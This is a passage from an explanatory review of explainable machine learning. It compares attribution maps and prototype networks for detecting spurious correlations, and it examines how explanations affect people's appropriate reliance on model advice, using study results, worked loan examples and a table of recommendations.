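These successes don't show how often people would find a fault they had no reason to expect. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) began with a visible fault, placing every bird in their training pictures against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the spurious signal.

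They compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that put all the importance on the background. They measured visual similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two, both variants of the gradient, scored below 0.08. On a second ideal map, which took account of how each method explained the background alone, the same two variants scored highest, at 0.89 and 0.98. Most methods therefore detected the background, but their ranking depends heavily on which ideal map is used.

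The maps were less useful for finding wrong labels. When the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, the maps for mislabelled pictures looked much like those from a network trained on the right labels (similarities from 0.73 to 0.99).

Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling classifiers of dog breeds. The testers saw pictures, predictions and attribution maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With three attribution methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds, which some testers still recommended. Testers rejected models with mislabelled training data or randomised weights more firmly, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. A model that relies on a spurious signal can still predict the right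 breed, so testers may not have that clue.

In a follow-up, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied what happens when the user doesn't know the spurious signal. They used X-rays of hands, labelled by stage of bone development, X-rays of knees, and pictures of dogs. They linked one class to a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To check that a network had learned the signal, they added it to pictures the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network faulty if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the linked class, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class.

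They measured three similarities between maps, again with SSIM:

- Known signal: the faulty network's map of a marked picture, compared with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. High is good.
- Unknown signal: the faulty and normal networks' maps of the same unmarked picture. High is bad, because nothing in the faulty network's map looks unusual.
- False alarm: the two networks' maps of the same marked picture. High is bad, because the normal network looks faulty too.

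The results for the hand X-rays were:

| | Tag: known | Tag: unknown | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known | Blur: unknown | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

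SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the picture with added noise. All four methods highlighted a known tag fairly well but largely missed the blur. Even a perfect map of the blur would only highlight the background, so a viewer might conclude that the network was using the objects there.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag. The similarity scores alone clearly support this only for guided backpropagation. As a rule of thumb, the researchers treat a similarity between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak, so the other methods' maps did differ between the two networks. But an analyst who has only the faulty network can't make that comparison, and a difference between two maps of an unmarked hand wouldn't reveal a tag anyway.

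The false alarms are a more serious problem. The normal networks' maps also highlighted the tag, with similarities to the ideal map between 0.46 and 0.61. On the dog pictures, the plain gradient's map was closer to the ideal map for the normal network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A map that highlights the tag is therefore only a reason to run the model again with the tag removed.

The study also tested two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. It finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that separates those examples from other pictures, then checks whether moving in that direction raises the score. The method detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but had difficulty detecting the blur. When they tested only medically relevant concepts,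 such as the wrist, the results gave no sign that the network was faulty.

The other method ranked training pictures by their influence on a prediction. For a marked X-ray, the faulty network's top-ranked training pictures included more marked ones, so someone who chose a marked X-ray and noticed the pattern could discover the tag. But the fault also made the ranking look better on a common quality score, the share of top-ranked pictures from the same class as the test picture, because the marked pictures all belonged to one class. The researchers computed influence on a simpler model trained to imitate the network, so these results also depend on that model.

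Finally, 200 people rated dog-breed models on the same scale from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The median ratings were:

| | Not told, normal model | Not told, faulty model | Told, normal model | Told, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
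| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who had not been told about the fault did not conclusively reject the faulty model, whichever explanation method they used. Among those who had been told, only users of concept activation conclusively rejected it. Still, people in the uninformed group who saw SmoothGrad or concept activation rated the faulty model a point lower than the normal one. That difference might prompt further checks, but a median rating of 3 would not stop a hospital or a bank from using a model.

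The main reason for the failure is that an explanation of a picture without the tag can't show what the network would do with the tag. At most, the map might highlight an empty corner, which would mean little to someone who had never seen a tag there. To find the fault, an analyst has to choose a picture with the tag and explain the class linked to it, and both choices are much easier for someone who already suspects the tag.

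### Forbidding a prototype

With a list of prototypes, a person doesn't have to choose the right picture to examine. The prototypes of a network such as ProtoPNet are patches of real training pictures, so if the network learns to use a hospital tag, the tag can appear among them. A person who reads the list can notice the tag without having suspected it. SpRAy has a similar advantage because it searches the attribution maps of a whole dataset, so the benefit comes from the global explanation rather than from prototypes alone.

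Bontempelli and colleagues built a correction method, ProtoPDebug, on this idea. It repeats four steps:

1. For each prototype, show the user the training pictures that match it best, five or ten of them in the experiments.
2. If the user marks a match as spurious, cut out the region that contains 95% of the prototype's activation and add it to a forbidden set, for one class or for all. If the match looks especially good, add the region to a valid set.
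3. Train the network further, with two extra terms in its loss function.
4. Show the new prototypes, and stop when the user finds nothing spurious.

For v classes, the extra terms are:

forgetting = (1/v) Σ (highest similarity between a prototype of the class and a patch forbidden for it)

remembering = −(1/v) Σ (lowest similarity between a prototype of the class and a valid patch for it)

If a prototype is at a squared distance of 0.1 from a forbidden patch, ProtoPNet's formula gives a similarity of 2.40. Moving it to a squared distance of 3.0 reduces the similarity to 0.29. The forgetting term stays in place during later training, which discourages the network from learning the same patch again. The remembering term could produce duplicate prototypes, because if the valid patches are a head and a wing, it pulls the head prototype towards the wing as well.

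Older methods correct attributions instead. "Right for the right reasons" (RRR) requires a mask m for each training case, with 1 for a relevant feature and 0 for an irrelevant one, and adds this penalty to the loss:

RRR = (1/n) Σ ‖(1 − m) × gradient‖²

For the faulty loan model, the gradient of Q's score is 0 for income, −4 for debt and 5 for years at address. If the mask marks only years at address as irrelevant, Q's penalty is 5² = 25. Under the old formula it would be 0. (RRR normally uses the gradient of a class probability, but the principle is the same.) The same mask would work for every applicant, because years at address is always the same column. In photographs, the position of the irrelevant pixels varies, so somebody has to draw a mask for each picture. IAIA-BL, a method for prototype networks, also uses such masks and penalises prototypes that match the irrelevant pixels.

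To compare how much human input the methods need, Bontempelli and colleagues took five bird species and added a coloured square to the training pictures of three of them. They gave ProtoPDebug one example of each square, three corrections in all. On test pictures without squares, it did as well as a ProtoPNet trained on pictures without squares. IAIA-BL with three masks did no better than an uncorrected network, and even with masks for all of the roughly 200 training pictures, it didn't fully repair the fault. They did not test RRR. The test favoured ProtoPDebug, because each square is the same in every picture and the researchers supplied the corrections themselves.

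In a second test, they looked for spurious signals that occurred naturally in the image backgrounds of five bird species. After two rounds of corrections, the average F1 score, which combines the share of a species' birds that the network finds with how often it is right when it names that species, rose from 0.56 to 0.62. The share of the prototypes' activation that fell on the bird rose from 0.68 to 0.88. For one species, the network relied on tree branches at first and on a chain after the correction. The five species were among those whose backgrounds misled ProtoPNet most, so typical gains are probably smaller.

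The hardest test was diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays, where networks tend to rely on text and other traces of how each image was made. The F1 score on X-rays from other sources rose from 0.26 to 0.54, a large improvement but still a poor result. If the score refers to the positive class, calling every test X-ray positive would give 0.51.

### When the list doesn't reveal the fault

A prototype is a patch of a picture, so it shows a tag or a square well but a diffuse signal, such as a blur, badly. If a model relied on background blur, the prototype might be a patch of blurred grass, and a user who forbade "grass" would have misunderstood the fault. Image compression would be even harder to recognise in a patch. Bontempelli and colleagues acknowledge that debugging becomes difficult if people can't understand the prototypes.

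Even a readable patch can mislead the user, because a match may depend on pixels outside the highlighted region. The patch that the user forbids may therefore not contain the signal. A list of 2,000 prototypes may also be too long to read.

Ordinary people can remove visible signals from a model once they know what to look for. In a test reported in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025), 31 people recruited online edited a bird classifier that had learned to use coloured squares to identify some of its 200 species. They were told to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square, and they removed 81 on average, in about 34 minutes. The test did not show whether they would have discovered the squares on their own.

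The tool they used, Proto-RSet, doesn't retrain the network. It leaves the embedding and the prototypes unchanged and approximates the set of all final-layer weights w that keep the training loss below a limit θ:

½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ θ − loss(w*)

Here w* is the best weight vector, and H describes how quickly the loss rises around it. To remove a prototype, the tool requires its weight to be zero. If a weight vector in the set satisfies that, the tool switches to it. Otherwise, it warns the user. Proto-RSet's calculations took 2.1 minutes per user, compared with 93.7 minutes for ProtoPDebug with the same removals. The average change in accuracy was similar, −0.5 points for Proto-RSet and +0.8 for ProtoPDebug, but ProtoPDebug's results varied far more.

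Donnelly and colleagues also edited a classifier of skin lesions. They judged ten of its 21 prototypes to be duplicates or focused on something other than the lesion. Removing nine of them raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. The tool warned against removing the tenth, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. They present the warning as an advantage, and it does prevent accidental damage. But the tool bases its warnings on the training loss, and relying on a spurious signal lowers that loss. It may therefore warn most strongly against removing the spurious signals the model depends on most.

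### Faults that return after a correction

Removing a prototype may not remove the spurious signal, because other prototypes can carry the same information. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) tested this with six users and PIP-Net. In Waterbirds, one of the datasets used, the network must separate water birds from land birds, but most training pictures show each kind in its usual surroundings. The best test of a correction is accuracy on the group the network classifies least accurately, such as water birds photographed on land.

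| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 71.9 | 52.4 |
| Spurious prototypes removed | 74.4 | 55.0 |
| Removed, then retrained | 72.5 | 53.3 |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6 | 52.4 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 |

Retraining on the same pictures undid much of the small gain from removal, and ProtoPDebug did not help, although it had succeeded on the coloured squares. A square is one fixed pattern, whereas many different patches can show water or forest, so forbidding a few examples probably leaves many others to learn from. PIP-Net also differs from the network for which Bontempelli and colleagues designed the method. Average accuracy on Waterbirds stayed between 92% and 94% throughout, so users could have learned almost nothing from it about whether a correction had worked.

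CBDebug, Enouen and Galhotra's own method, changes the training data. It first records how strongly each training picture activates the prototypes that the user rejected. A second classifier estimates the probability η that a picture's activations and label come from a copy of the data with shuffled labels, where backgrounds and labels are unrelated. Each picture gets a weight of η/(1 − η). A water bird on grass might have an η of 0.8 and a weight of 4, while one on a lake might have an η of 0.2 and a weight of 0.25. The method also pastes rejected patches, such as bamboo, into some low-weight pictures to further weaken the link between backgrounds and labels.

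The improvement is incomplete, since the worst group on Waterbirds is still 14 points below the average. Results also varied between sessions, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points on Waterbirds.

The same experiment included a network that uses named concepts instead of picture patches. After users removed concepts such as "beach", "sea" and "forest", ordinary retraining made "water" and "bamboo" prominent. Checks after retraining therefore have to include concepts that nobody has rejected yet. Enouen and Galhotra also had a language model, instead of users, judge the concept names, and CBDebug again raised worst-group accuracy. This could reduce the human work in repeated checks, at least when the concepts have names.

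### The missing comparison

None of these studies shows whether people find unsuspected faults better with attributions or with prototypes. Adebayo and colleagues tested attributions and Donnelly and colleagues tested prototypes, but neither study included a group that saw the other kind of explanation. Donnelly and colleagues also told everyone what to remove. Enouen and Galhotra asked users to look for spurious concepts, but none of the users worked from attribution maps. Bontempelli and colleagues compared ways of correcting a fault, not of finding one.

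Examples may also make people more tolerant of errors. In two experiments reported in *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) showed a total of 349 people a network's classifications of handwritten digits, some with the three nearest neighbours from the training data. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated wrong classifications as slightly more correct when they saw the neighbours (1.82 against 1.62 in the first experiment, 1.40 against 1.24 in the second). Ratings of right classifications did not reliably change. People still recognised the errors, but a mistake seems more reasonable if, for example, a 6 was classified as a 0 and the neighbours are zeros that look like sixes. The result may not carry over to prototypes, because the experiments used nearest neighbours.

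A direct comparison of prototypes and attributions would need a single prototype network with a planted fault, since researchers can compute attributions for it too. Participants would be randomly assigned to see either the network's prototypes or clustered attribution maps, with the same time limit and no hint about the fault. Both groups would also have to judge a network without the fault, because otherwise a method that makes people suspicious of every model would look like a success.

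## Measuring whether explanations help people rely on a model correctly

Most people use a model's output to make a decision, not to debug the model. A loan officer, for example, has to decide whether to follow the model's recommendation to refuse Q's application. An explanation helps if it leads the officer to follow the model's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Researchers call this appropriate reliance, and they call following wrong advice overreliance. Even a perfectly faithful explanation can fail to help, because the officer may not read it or may find any explanation reassuring.

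### Trust and reliance

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper critical of post hoc explanations, defines trust as psychological confidence in a system and reliance as practical dependence on it. An officer may distrust the model but still follow it because overruling it means extra paperwork. Another may report complete trust in the model on a questionnaire, yet overrule it whenever they disagree with it.

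Many researchers have measured only people's attitudes toward a model. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 user studies of explanations. Explanations generally made people feel that they understood the model better, but tests of their actual understanding had mixed results. The effects on trust were also mixed, and more trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the model too little.

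In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) looked at a narrower group of 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through people's decisions. They conclude that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on a model appropriately. Someone may trust a model highly just because it tends to agree with them.

Asking people which explanation they prefer doesn't reliably show which one helps them. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, gave 26 people both feature attributions and similar examples. (This is a different Chen from the one behind ProtoPNet.) Eleven preferred the attributions, which they often found easier to take in, but seven of those eleven made more accurate decisions with the examples.

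### Deciding twice

To measure reliance, researchers usually have people decide twice. A participant first decides alone, then sees the model's advice, with or without an explanation, and then gives a final decision. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a design like this. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for it in 2023, and Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, used them to compare explanations. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of a person's mistakes that they correct after seeing right advice. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first decisions that they keep after seeing wrong advice. Counting cases:

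RAIR = (first decision wrong, advice right, final decision right) / (first decision wrong, advice right)

RSR = (first decision right, advice wrong, final decision right) / (first decision right, advice wrong)

Suppose the bank tests an officer on 20 old loans. It knows which customers repaid, so it knows the right decision in each case.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First decision right | 7 cases | 4 cases |
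| First decision wrong | 5 cases | 4 cases |

After seeing the advice, the officer corrects three of the five mistakes in the left column, for an RAIR of 60%. Of the four right decisions in the right column, the officer keeps three, for an RSR of 75%. If nothing else changes, the officer goes from 11 right decisions to 13:

change in right decisions = RAIR × 5 − (1 − RSR) × 4 = 3 − 1 = 2

The model alone gets 12 right, so the officer with the model does better than either alone. Researchers call this complementary performance.

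Neither measure is very informative alone, because an officer who always follows the advice has an RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who always ignores it has the reverse.

These calculations require the officer's first decision, made without the advice. In the example, the officer's final decision matches the wrong advice in five of eight cases. In four of those five, the officer had already made the same mistake alone, so the advice caused only one error. Judged by the final decisions alone, the officer would seem to overrely heavily on the advice.

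A drawback of the design is that making a first decision may change how people respond to advice. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on student records in which the longer people had spent on their first decision, the less likely they were to change it. An officer who sees the advice together with the application might therefore follow it more often than an officer in one of these studies.

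If researchers pool everyone's cases, people whose first answers are often wrong count for more in the RAIR. Casolin and colleagues avoid this by calculating both measures for each person and then averaging across people. But a person who never disagreed with the model has no relevant cases, so they assign that person an arbitrary 50%.

### Two comparisons with opposite patterns

In the study by Chen and colleagues, 26 people each judged either whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or, from an online biography, which of five professions a person had. After some practice, they judged 16 cases without help, then judged the same cases again with a model's advice while thinking aloud. For eight cases they saw LIME attributions, and for the other eight they saw the two nearest neighbours from the training data, each with the model's prediction and the true answer. The researchers picked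 the cases so that the advice was right on 10 of the 16.

| Accuracy | Alone | With LIME | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

With neighbours, people achieved complementary performance on both tasks. With LIME, they followed the advice more whether it was right or wrong, so they were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Chen and colleagues call the numbers exploratory because there were so few participants. The gain from neighbours was statistically significant for professions (p = 0.04) but only marginal for income (p = 0.07).

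Casolin and colleagues tested more participants (274) on a different task. People identified the birds in 12 photographs, using a reference picture of each species. The model was right on seven of the 12, or 58%, and participants were told only that it was about as accurate as an average person. One group saw the advice alone. Each of the other groups also saw SHAP attributions, the two nearest neighbours, or the neighbours with SHAP attributions drawn on them. The neighbours were unlabelled.

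| | RAIR | RSR | First accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 41.1% | 88.8% | 59.7% | 66.9% |
| Attributions | 33.1% | 83.7% | 61.4% | 65.5% |
| Neighbours | 49.0% | 79.3% | 58.1% | 65.4% |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 57.8% | 63.4% |

The two groups that saw neighbours were more willing to accept right advice than the group that saw only attributions. The size of this difference in RAIR is very uncertain, with a 99% confidence interval of 0.3 to 32.9 percentage points. Casolin and colleagues did not show that neighbours also raised RAIR compared with no explanation. Neighbours did make people more likely to accept wrong advice than no explanation did (the 95% confidence interval for the drop in RSR is 1.0 to 24.6 points). The study did not show that neighbours had this effect compared with attributions alone.

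The effects of neighbours on RAIR and RSR almost cancel out in final accuracy. People's first answers were right about 58% of the time, so an average person had about 2.9 mistakes that right advice could correct (42% of the 7 cases with right advice) and 2.9 right answers that wrong advice could spoil (58% of the 5 cases with wrong advice). At the measured rates, a person would correct 1.2 mistakes and spoil 0.3 right answers without an explanation, compared with 1.4 and 0.6 with neighbours. Either way, accuracy rises by about 7 points, close to the 7.2 and 7.3 points that Casolin and colleagues report.

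The balance would be different for a more accurate model. If the advice were right in 90 of 100 cases and the same rates applied, right advice could correct about 38 mistakes, and wrong advice could turn only about six right answers into wrong ones. People shown neighbours would then get about two more answers right than people shown advice alone. But the rates might change, since people who know that a model is usually right may stop checking it.

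Chen and colleagues don't report RAIR or RSR, but their breakdown of the decisions contains the numbers needed to calculate both. The table combines their two tasks.

| | RAIR, attributions | RAIR, neighbours | RSR, attributions | RSR, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 71% | 62% | 42% | 63% |
| Casolin and colleagues | 33% | 49% | 84% | 79% |

In the smaller study, neighbours helped people resist wrong advice but made them slightly less willing to accept right advice. The larger study found the reverse. The overall levels aren't comparable, partly because Chen and colleagues' participants had made their first decisions in an earlier round. Participants often didn't recognise the cases when they saw them again, so they probably felt less committed to their first answers.

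RAIR and RSR also leave out one benefit that Chen and colleagues observed. When their first decision and the advice were both wrong, people still reached the right answer in 10 of 40 cases with neighbours, compared with 3 of 47 with LIME.

Other comparisons have produced mixed results. Humer and colleagues tested heat maps, nearest neighbours and concepts with 501 people on an image classification task. According to Casolin and colleagues, the heat maps had no significant effect, while the nearest neighbours helped people identify wrong advice but not right advice. Du and colleagues found no significant difference between attributions and examples in how often people accepted recommendations in a clinical setting. Wang and Yin found that attributions supported appropriate reliance better than examples did.

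In *Who's the Author?* (Bao, Baumler and colleagues, 2025), 95 people tried to identify who wrote texts. A language model generated two kinds of explanation: example rewrites that illustrated a style, and feature-based explanations in the form of written reasons. Neither kind improved accuracy. The rewrites supported appropriate reliance, but showing both kinds together increased overreliance. Casolin and colleagues' combined group also had the lowest RSR of their four groups, although they couldn't show that it differed from the group with neighbours alone.

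### What the examples revealed about the model

The two main comparisons differ in what people saw beside each example. Chen and colleagues' participants saw the true answers as well as the model's predictions, so they could see where the model had gone wrong on similar cases. Adding up the published counts shows how much this mattered when the advice was wrong:

| What people saw with wrong advice | Final decision right |
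|---|---|
| Neighbours, model wrong on both | 20 of 23 |
| Neighbours, model wrong on one | 5 of 22 |
| Neighbours, model right on both | 9 of 33 |
| LIME attributions | 16 of 78 |

When the model had misjudged both neighbours, people nearly always ended up with the right answer. In the other 55 cases with neighbours, they ended up with it 25% of the time, not much more than the 21% with LIME. Two misjudged neighbours were also a reliable warning of wrong advice, because the model never misjudged both when its advice was right. The neighbours' true answers therefore probably account for most of the advantage over LIME, though the cases with two misjudged neighbours might also have been easier.

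Casolin and colleagues left out the labels to make the comparison with attributions fair, since attributions don't include such information. Without labels, neighbours that look similar to the bird being identified can make wrong advice look right. In four of the five cases where the advice was wrong, both neighbours belonged to the species that the model had wrongly suggested. In an earlier study of bird identification, Morrison and colleagues noted that examples consistent with wrong advice were particularly likely to mislead experts. Ford and colleagues found in their digit experiments that neighbours also made people more tolerant of mistakes.

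In the second part of their study, Casolin and colleagues asked people to predict the model's answer from the explanation alone. When the model was wrong and both neighbours belonged to the species it suggested, people guessed its answer 33.6 points more often than with attributions. This is weak evidence of better understanding, because two pictures of a species more or less give the answer away. Casolin and colleagues acknowledge that people could work out what the model predicted without knowing why. Being able to work out its answer evidently didn't help people reject wrong advice.

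The choice of examples could also explain Wang and Yin's result. Chen and colleagues point out that Wang and Yin showed only examples the model had classified correctly, one from the predicted class and one from another. People therefore never saw the model make a mistake on a similar case.

A bank could offer only part of what helped Chen and colleagues' participants. It knows whether customer 2 repaid, but not whether customers 4, 5 and 6 would have, because it refused them loans. If it shows an officer customer 4 to justify refusing Q, the only label available is the model's own decision. This gives the officer some evidence that the model treats similar people alike, but none that its decisions are accurate.

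### Tests of actual prototypes

Most of the "example-based" evidence concerns nearest neighbours rather than prototypes, and researchers sometimes blur the distinction. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024) describes Chen and colleagues' result, in its review of earlier work, as a finding about prototypes, although the participants saw nearest neighbours.

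The result probably wouldn't carry over to prototypes. It came mainly from the pair of misjudged neighbours, and a prototype is unlikely to provide that kind of warning, because a method that picks typical members of each predicted class will tend to pick cases that the model gets right. A prototype can still raise doubts if a person notices that it doesn't look much like the case in question.

HIVE, a study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, tested this second kind of check. It included ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, and participants rated how similar the matched pairs of image patches looked. Chen and colleagues report that people relied less on wrong predictions with prototypes than with feature-based explanations. But part of this benefit may come from the rating task, which made people compare the patches more carefully than they might have otherwise. HIVE also gave little reason for confidence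 in either kind of explanation, since people tended to believe even wrong predictions when they were explained.

Gallée and colleagues tested prototypes with six radiologists at a German hospital, four of whom had more than nine years of experience. The model, Proto-Caps, predicts whether a lung nodule, a small spot on a CT scan, is malignant. It first scores visual attributes that radiologists use, such as how round the nodule is and how sharp its edge is. These scores describe the nodule, so they aren't feature attributions. For each attribute, the model also has prototypes, which are typical nodules with a given score.

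The radiologists assessed 36 nodules. For each, they saw the model's prediction alone, with attribute scores, or with both attribute scores and prototypes. The model was wrong in half the cases.

- When the model was right, the radiologists' accuracy rose with the amount of explanation and was highest with prototypes.
- When it was wrong, attribute scores made little difference to accuracy, but adding prototypes lowered it.
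- The radiologists' confidence in right predictions stayed about the same across the displays. Their confidence in wrong predictions tended to rise as the explanation grew.

Most of the radiologists nevertheless thought the explanations were useful. Five of the six said the scores helped them judge malignancy, and three said the prototypes did. They described the explanations as a second opinion and a reminder of what to look for.

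This is direct but weak evidence that prototypes can increase overreliance among experts. Each display used a different set of 12 nodules, so some of the differences could come from the nodules. The radiologists normally examine nodules in three dimensions but here saw only a single flat image, which Gallée and colleagues suspect made them easier to sway. They also gave no first decision before seeing the model's prediction, so we can't calculate RAIR or RSR, or tell how many of their mistakes they would have made without the model.

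### Effort, expertise and the task

An explanation can't help people who don't check the advice against it. Spillner and colleagues accidentally discovered how common this is. They had 283 people predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, with advice that was right in 11 of 15 cases. Some participants saw no explanation, and the rest saw the importance of each feature as coloured highlights, a bar chart or a text. To test attention, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of the explanations. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed the instruction.

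In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on their final decision. They took about half as long when the model's advice matched their own answer as when it didn't, and in the case with the hidden instruction, it matched everyone's answer. Their accuracy still rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the advice, so they were trying to solve the task. That is slightly below the model's 73%, so there was no complementary performance.

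When the model disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Since there were only two possible answers, the RAIR was 48% and the RSR was 66%. Texts held people's attention about four times as long as advice alone, but they seem to have persuaded people more than they informed them. Participants without AI experience who saw texts switched 77% of the time when the advice was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the texts barely helped them tell right advice from wrong.

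Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose work Casolin and colleagues discuss, explain such behaviour as a weighing of costs and benefits, in which people check an explanation if the effort seems worth it and otherwise go along with the model. Over five studies, explanations reduced overreliance when they were easier to understand, and people engaged with them more when they were paid more for good performance. Some of Casolin and colleagues' participants were crowd workers who earned five US cents for each correct final answer, so they had little reason to study a heat map for long. A bank officer has more at stake but also more applications to review.

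Lack of effort doesn't fully explain overreliance. Chen and colleagues had participants think aloud, which forced most of them to engage, yet LIME still increased overreliance. Some participants said the coloured words led them to skim the biography. When participants had no strong opinion, they often deferred to the model because nothing in the explanation looked wrong. Showing two neighbours beside a case disrupted their reading less, because they could study the case first and the neighbours afterwards.

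Expertise has no consistent effect either. People who know the subject have more to check an explanation against, but Morrison and colleagues' bird experts were especially easy to mislead with plausible examples, and Gallée and colleagues' radiologists could also be misled. In the experiment on student records, people with AI experience switched to wrong advice less often (32% against 40%), but also switched to right advice slightly less often (47% against 51%). They may have been more sceptical in general rather than better at spotting errors.

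The effect of attributions also depends on the task. Schemmer and colleagues found that attributions raised the RAIR in a text task with two possible answers, without a significant change in RSR. Casolin and colleagues saw no such benefit in a task with many bird species. Attributions may be easier to check when there are only two answers and the features are words that people understand. To check a suggested bird species, a person has to know which markings separate it from all the others.

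Raees and Papangelis list both example-based and feature-based explanations as having no effect on appropriate reliance. They cite only three studies for examples and two for features, so "no consistent effect so far" is a better reading. Measures that make people think harder, such as asking them to decide before they see the advice or getting a second opinion, had more positive results. Of the 22 studies, 20 used people without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated model instead of a real one.

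### Explanations that increase trust too much

Explanations may help people check a model's advice, but they may also make people less inclined to check it. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tried to separate these effects. They had 200 people judge whether cars were worth more or less than $15,000, and about half saw SHAP attributions with the model's advice. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to produce enough errors. After judging 12 cars, people rated how transparent and competent the model seemed and how much responsibility it had for the decisions.

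The researchers then estimated how these ratings related to the number of times someone gave up a right answer for wrong advice. Three routes lead from perceived transparency to such errors:

| Route | Association with errors |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.26 |
| Through greater trust in the model's competence | +0.21 |
| Through more responsibility assigned to the model | +0.22 |
| Total | +0.17 |

People who found the model more transparent were thus less likely to be misled than others with the same trust and sense of responsibility. But they also tended to trust the model more and hand over more responsibility to it, which outweighed the benefit. The total association between perceived transparency and switching to right advice was also 0.17, so people who found the model more transparent tended to follow it more, whether or not it was right.

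The experiment randomised only the SHAP charts. The ratings came after the task, so people who had often followed the model might have justified doing so by rating it as more competent. The charts also raised perceived transparency by only 0.19. Multiplying that by the total of 0.17 gives about 0.03, so any harm from the charts through these routes would be small.

An explanation can also lead people to trust a model by omitting features they would object to. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, asked law students whether they would trust a model that advises judges on bail. The model used race and gender, and hardly any of the students who saw its actual rules trusted it. Most of those who saw an explanation that omitted race and gender did trust it, even though the explanation reproduced nearly all of the model's decisions. The groups were small, but the difference was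 large, and the students' comments confirmed that they had looked for race and gender.

Such an explanation is possible whenever other features carry the same information, as when years at address stands in for income in the bank's records. High surrogate fidelity therefore doesn't guarantee that an explanation names the features the model uses. Someone choosing which prototypes to display could probably mislead people similarly by leaving out worrying cases, but Lakkaraju and Bastani tested only rules.

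Six other students could ask how the bail model treated people of different races and genders, instead of getting one fixed explanation. Only one of the six trusted the model.

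## Choosing between the two kinds and combining them

The right kind of explanation depends on the task, so the table lists a suggested default for each of six common tasks and a check to run before relying on the result. For refused applicants, it also lists a counterfactual explanation, which is a small change to the case that would alter the decision.

| Task | Choice | Reason | Check | Main risk |
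|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm a suspected spurious signal | Attributions for cases that contain it | They identify an input to change | Change only the signal and run the model again | Maps of a sound model may highlight the signal too |
| Look for unknown spurious signals | The model's full list of prototypes, or clustered attributions | Nobody has to pick the right case first | Edit the signal in several cases, and look for new ones after a correction | People may not recognise a diffuse signal, such as blur |
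| Judge whether a case is unusual | Distances to prototypes and nearest neighbours | Attributions don't show where past cases lie | Compare the distances with those between past cases | The distance may count features that the model ignores |
| Advise a decision-maker | Nearest neighbours with their true outcomes | They can reveal mistakes on similar cases | Test people with both right and wrong advice | Similar-looking examples can make wrong advice convincing |
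| Give reasons to a refused applicant | Attributions with independently filled features, plus a counterfactual | The reasons must be features that the model scored | Change the named features and score the case again | The comparison group can change which reasons come first |
| Summarise a model for an auditor | Feature importance, plus prototypes with their coverage and error rates | Importance omits the kinds of case, and prototypes omit the features that count | Measure surrogate fidelity on new cases, and shuffle correlated features together | The summary may not fit an individual such as Q |

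The first recommendation is the safest, because rerunning the model is a direct way to answer the question. The advice for decision-makers is the least certain, because studies of reliance have conflicting results and a bank cannot show true outcomes for the people it refused.

### Reasons for a refused applicant

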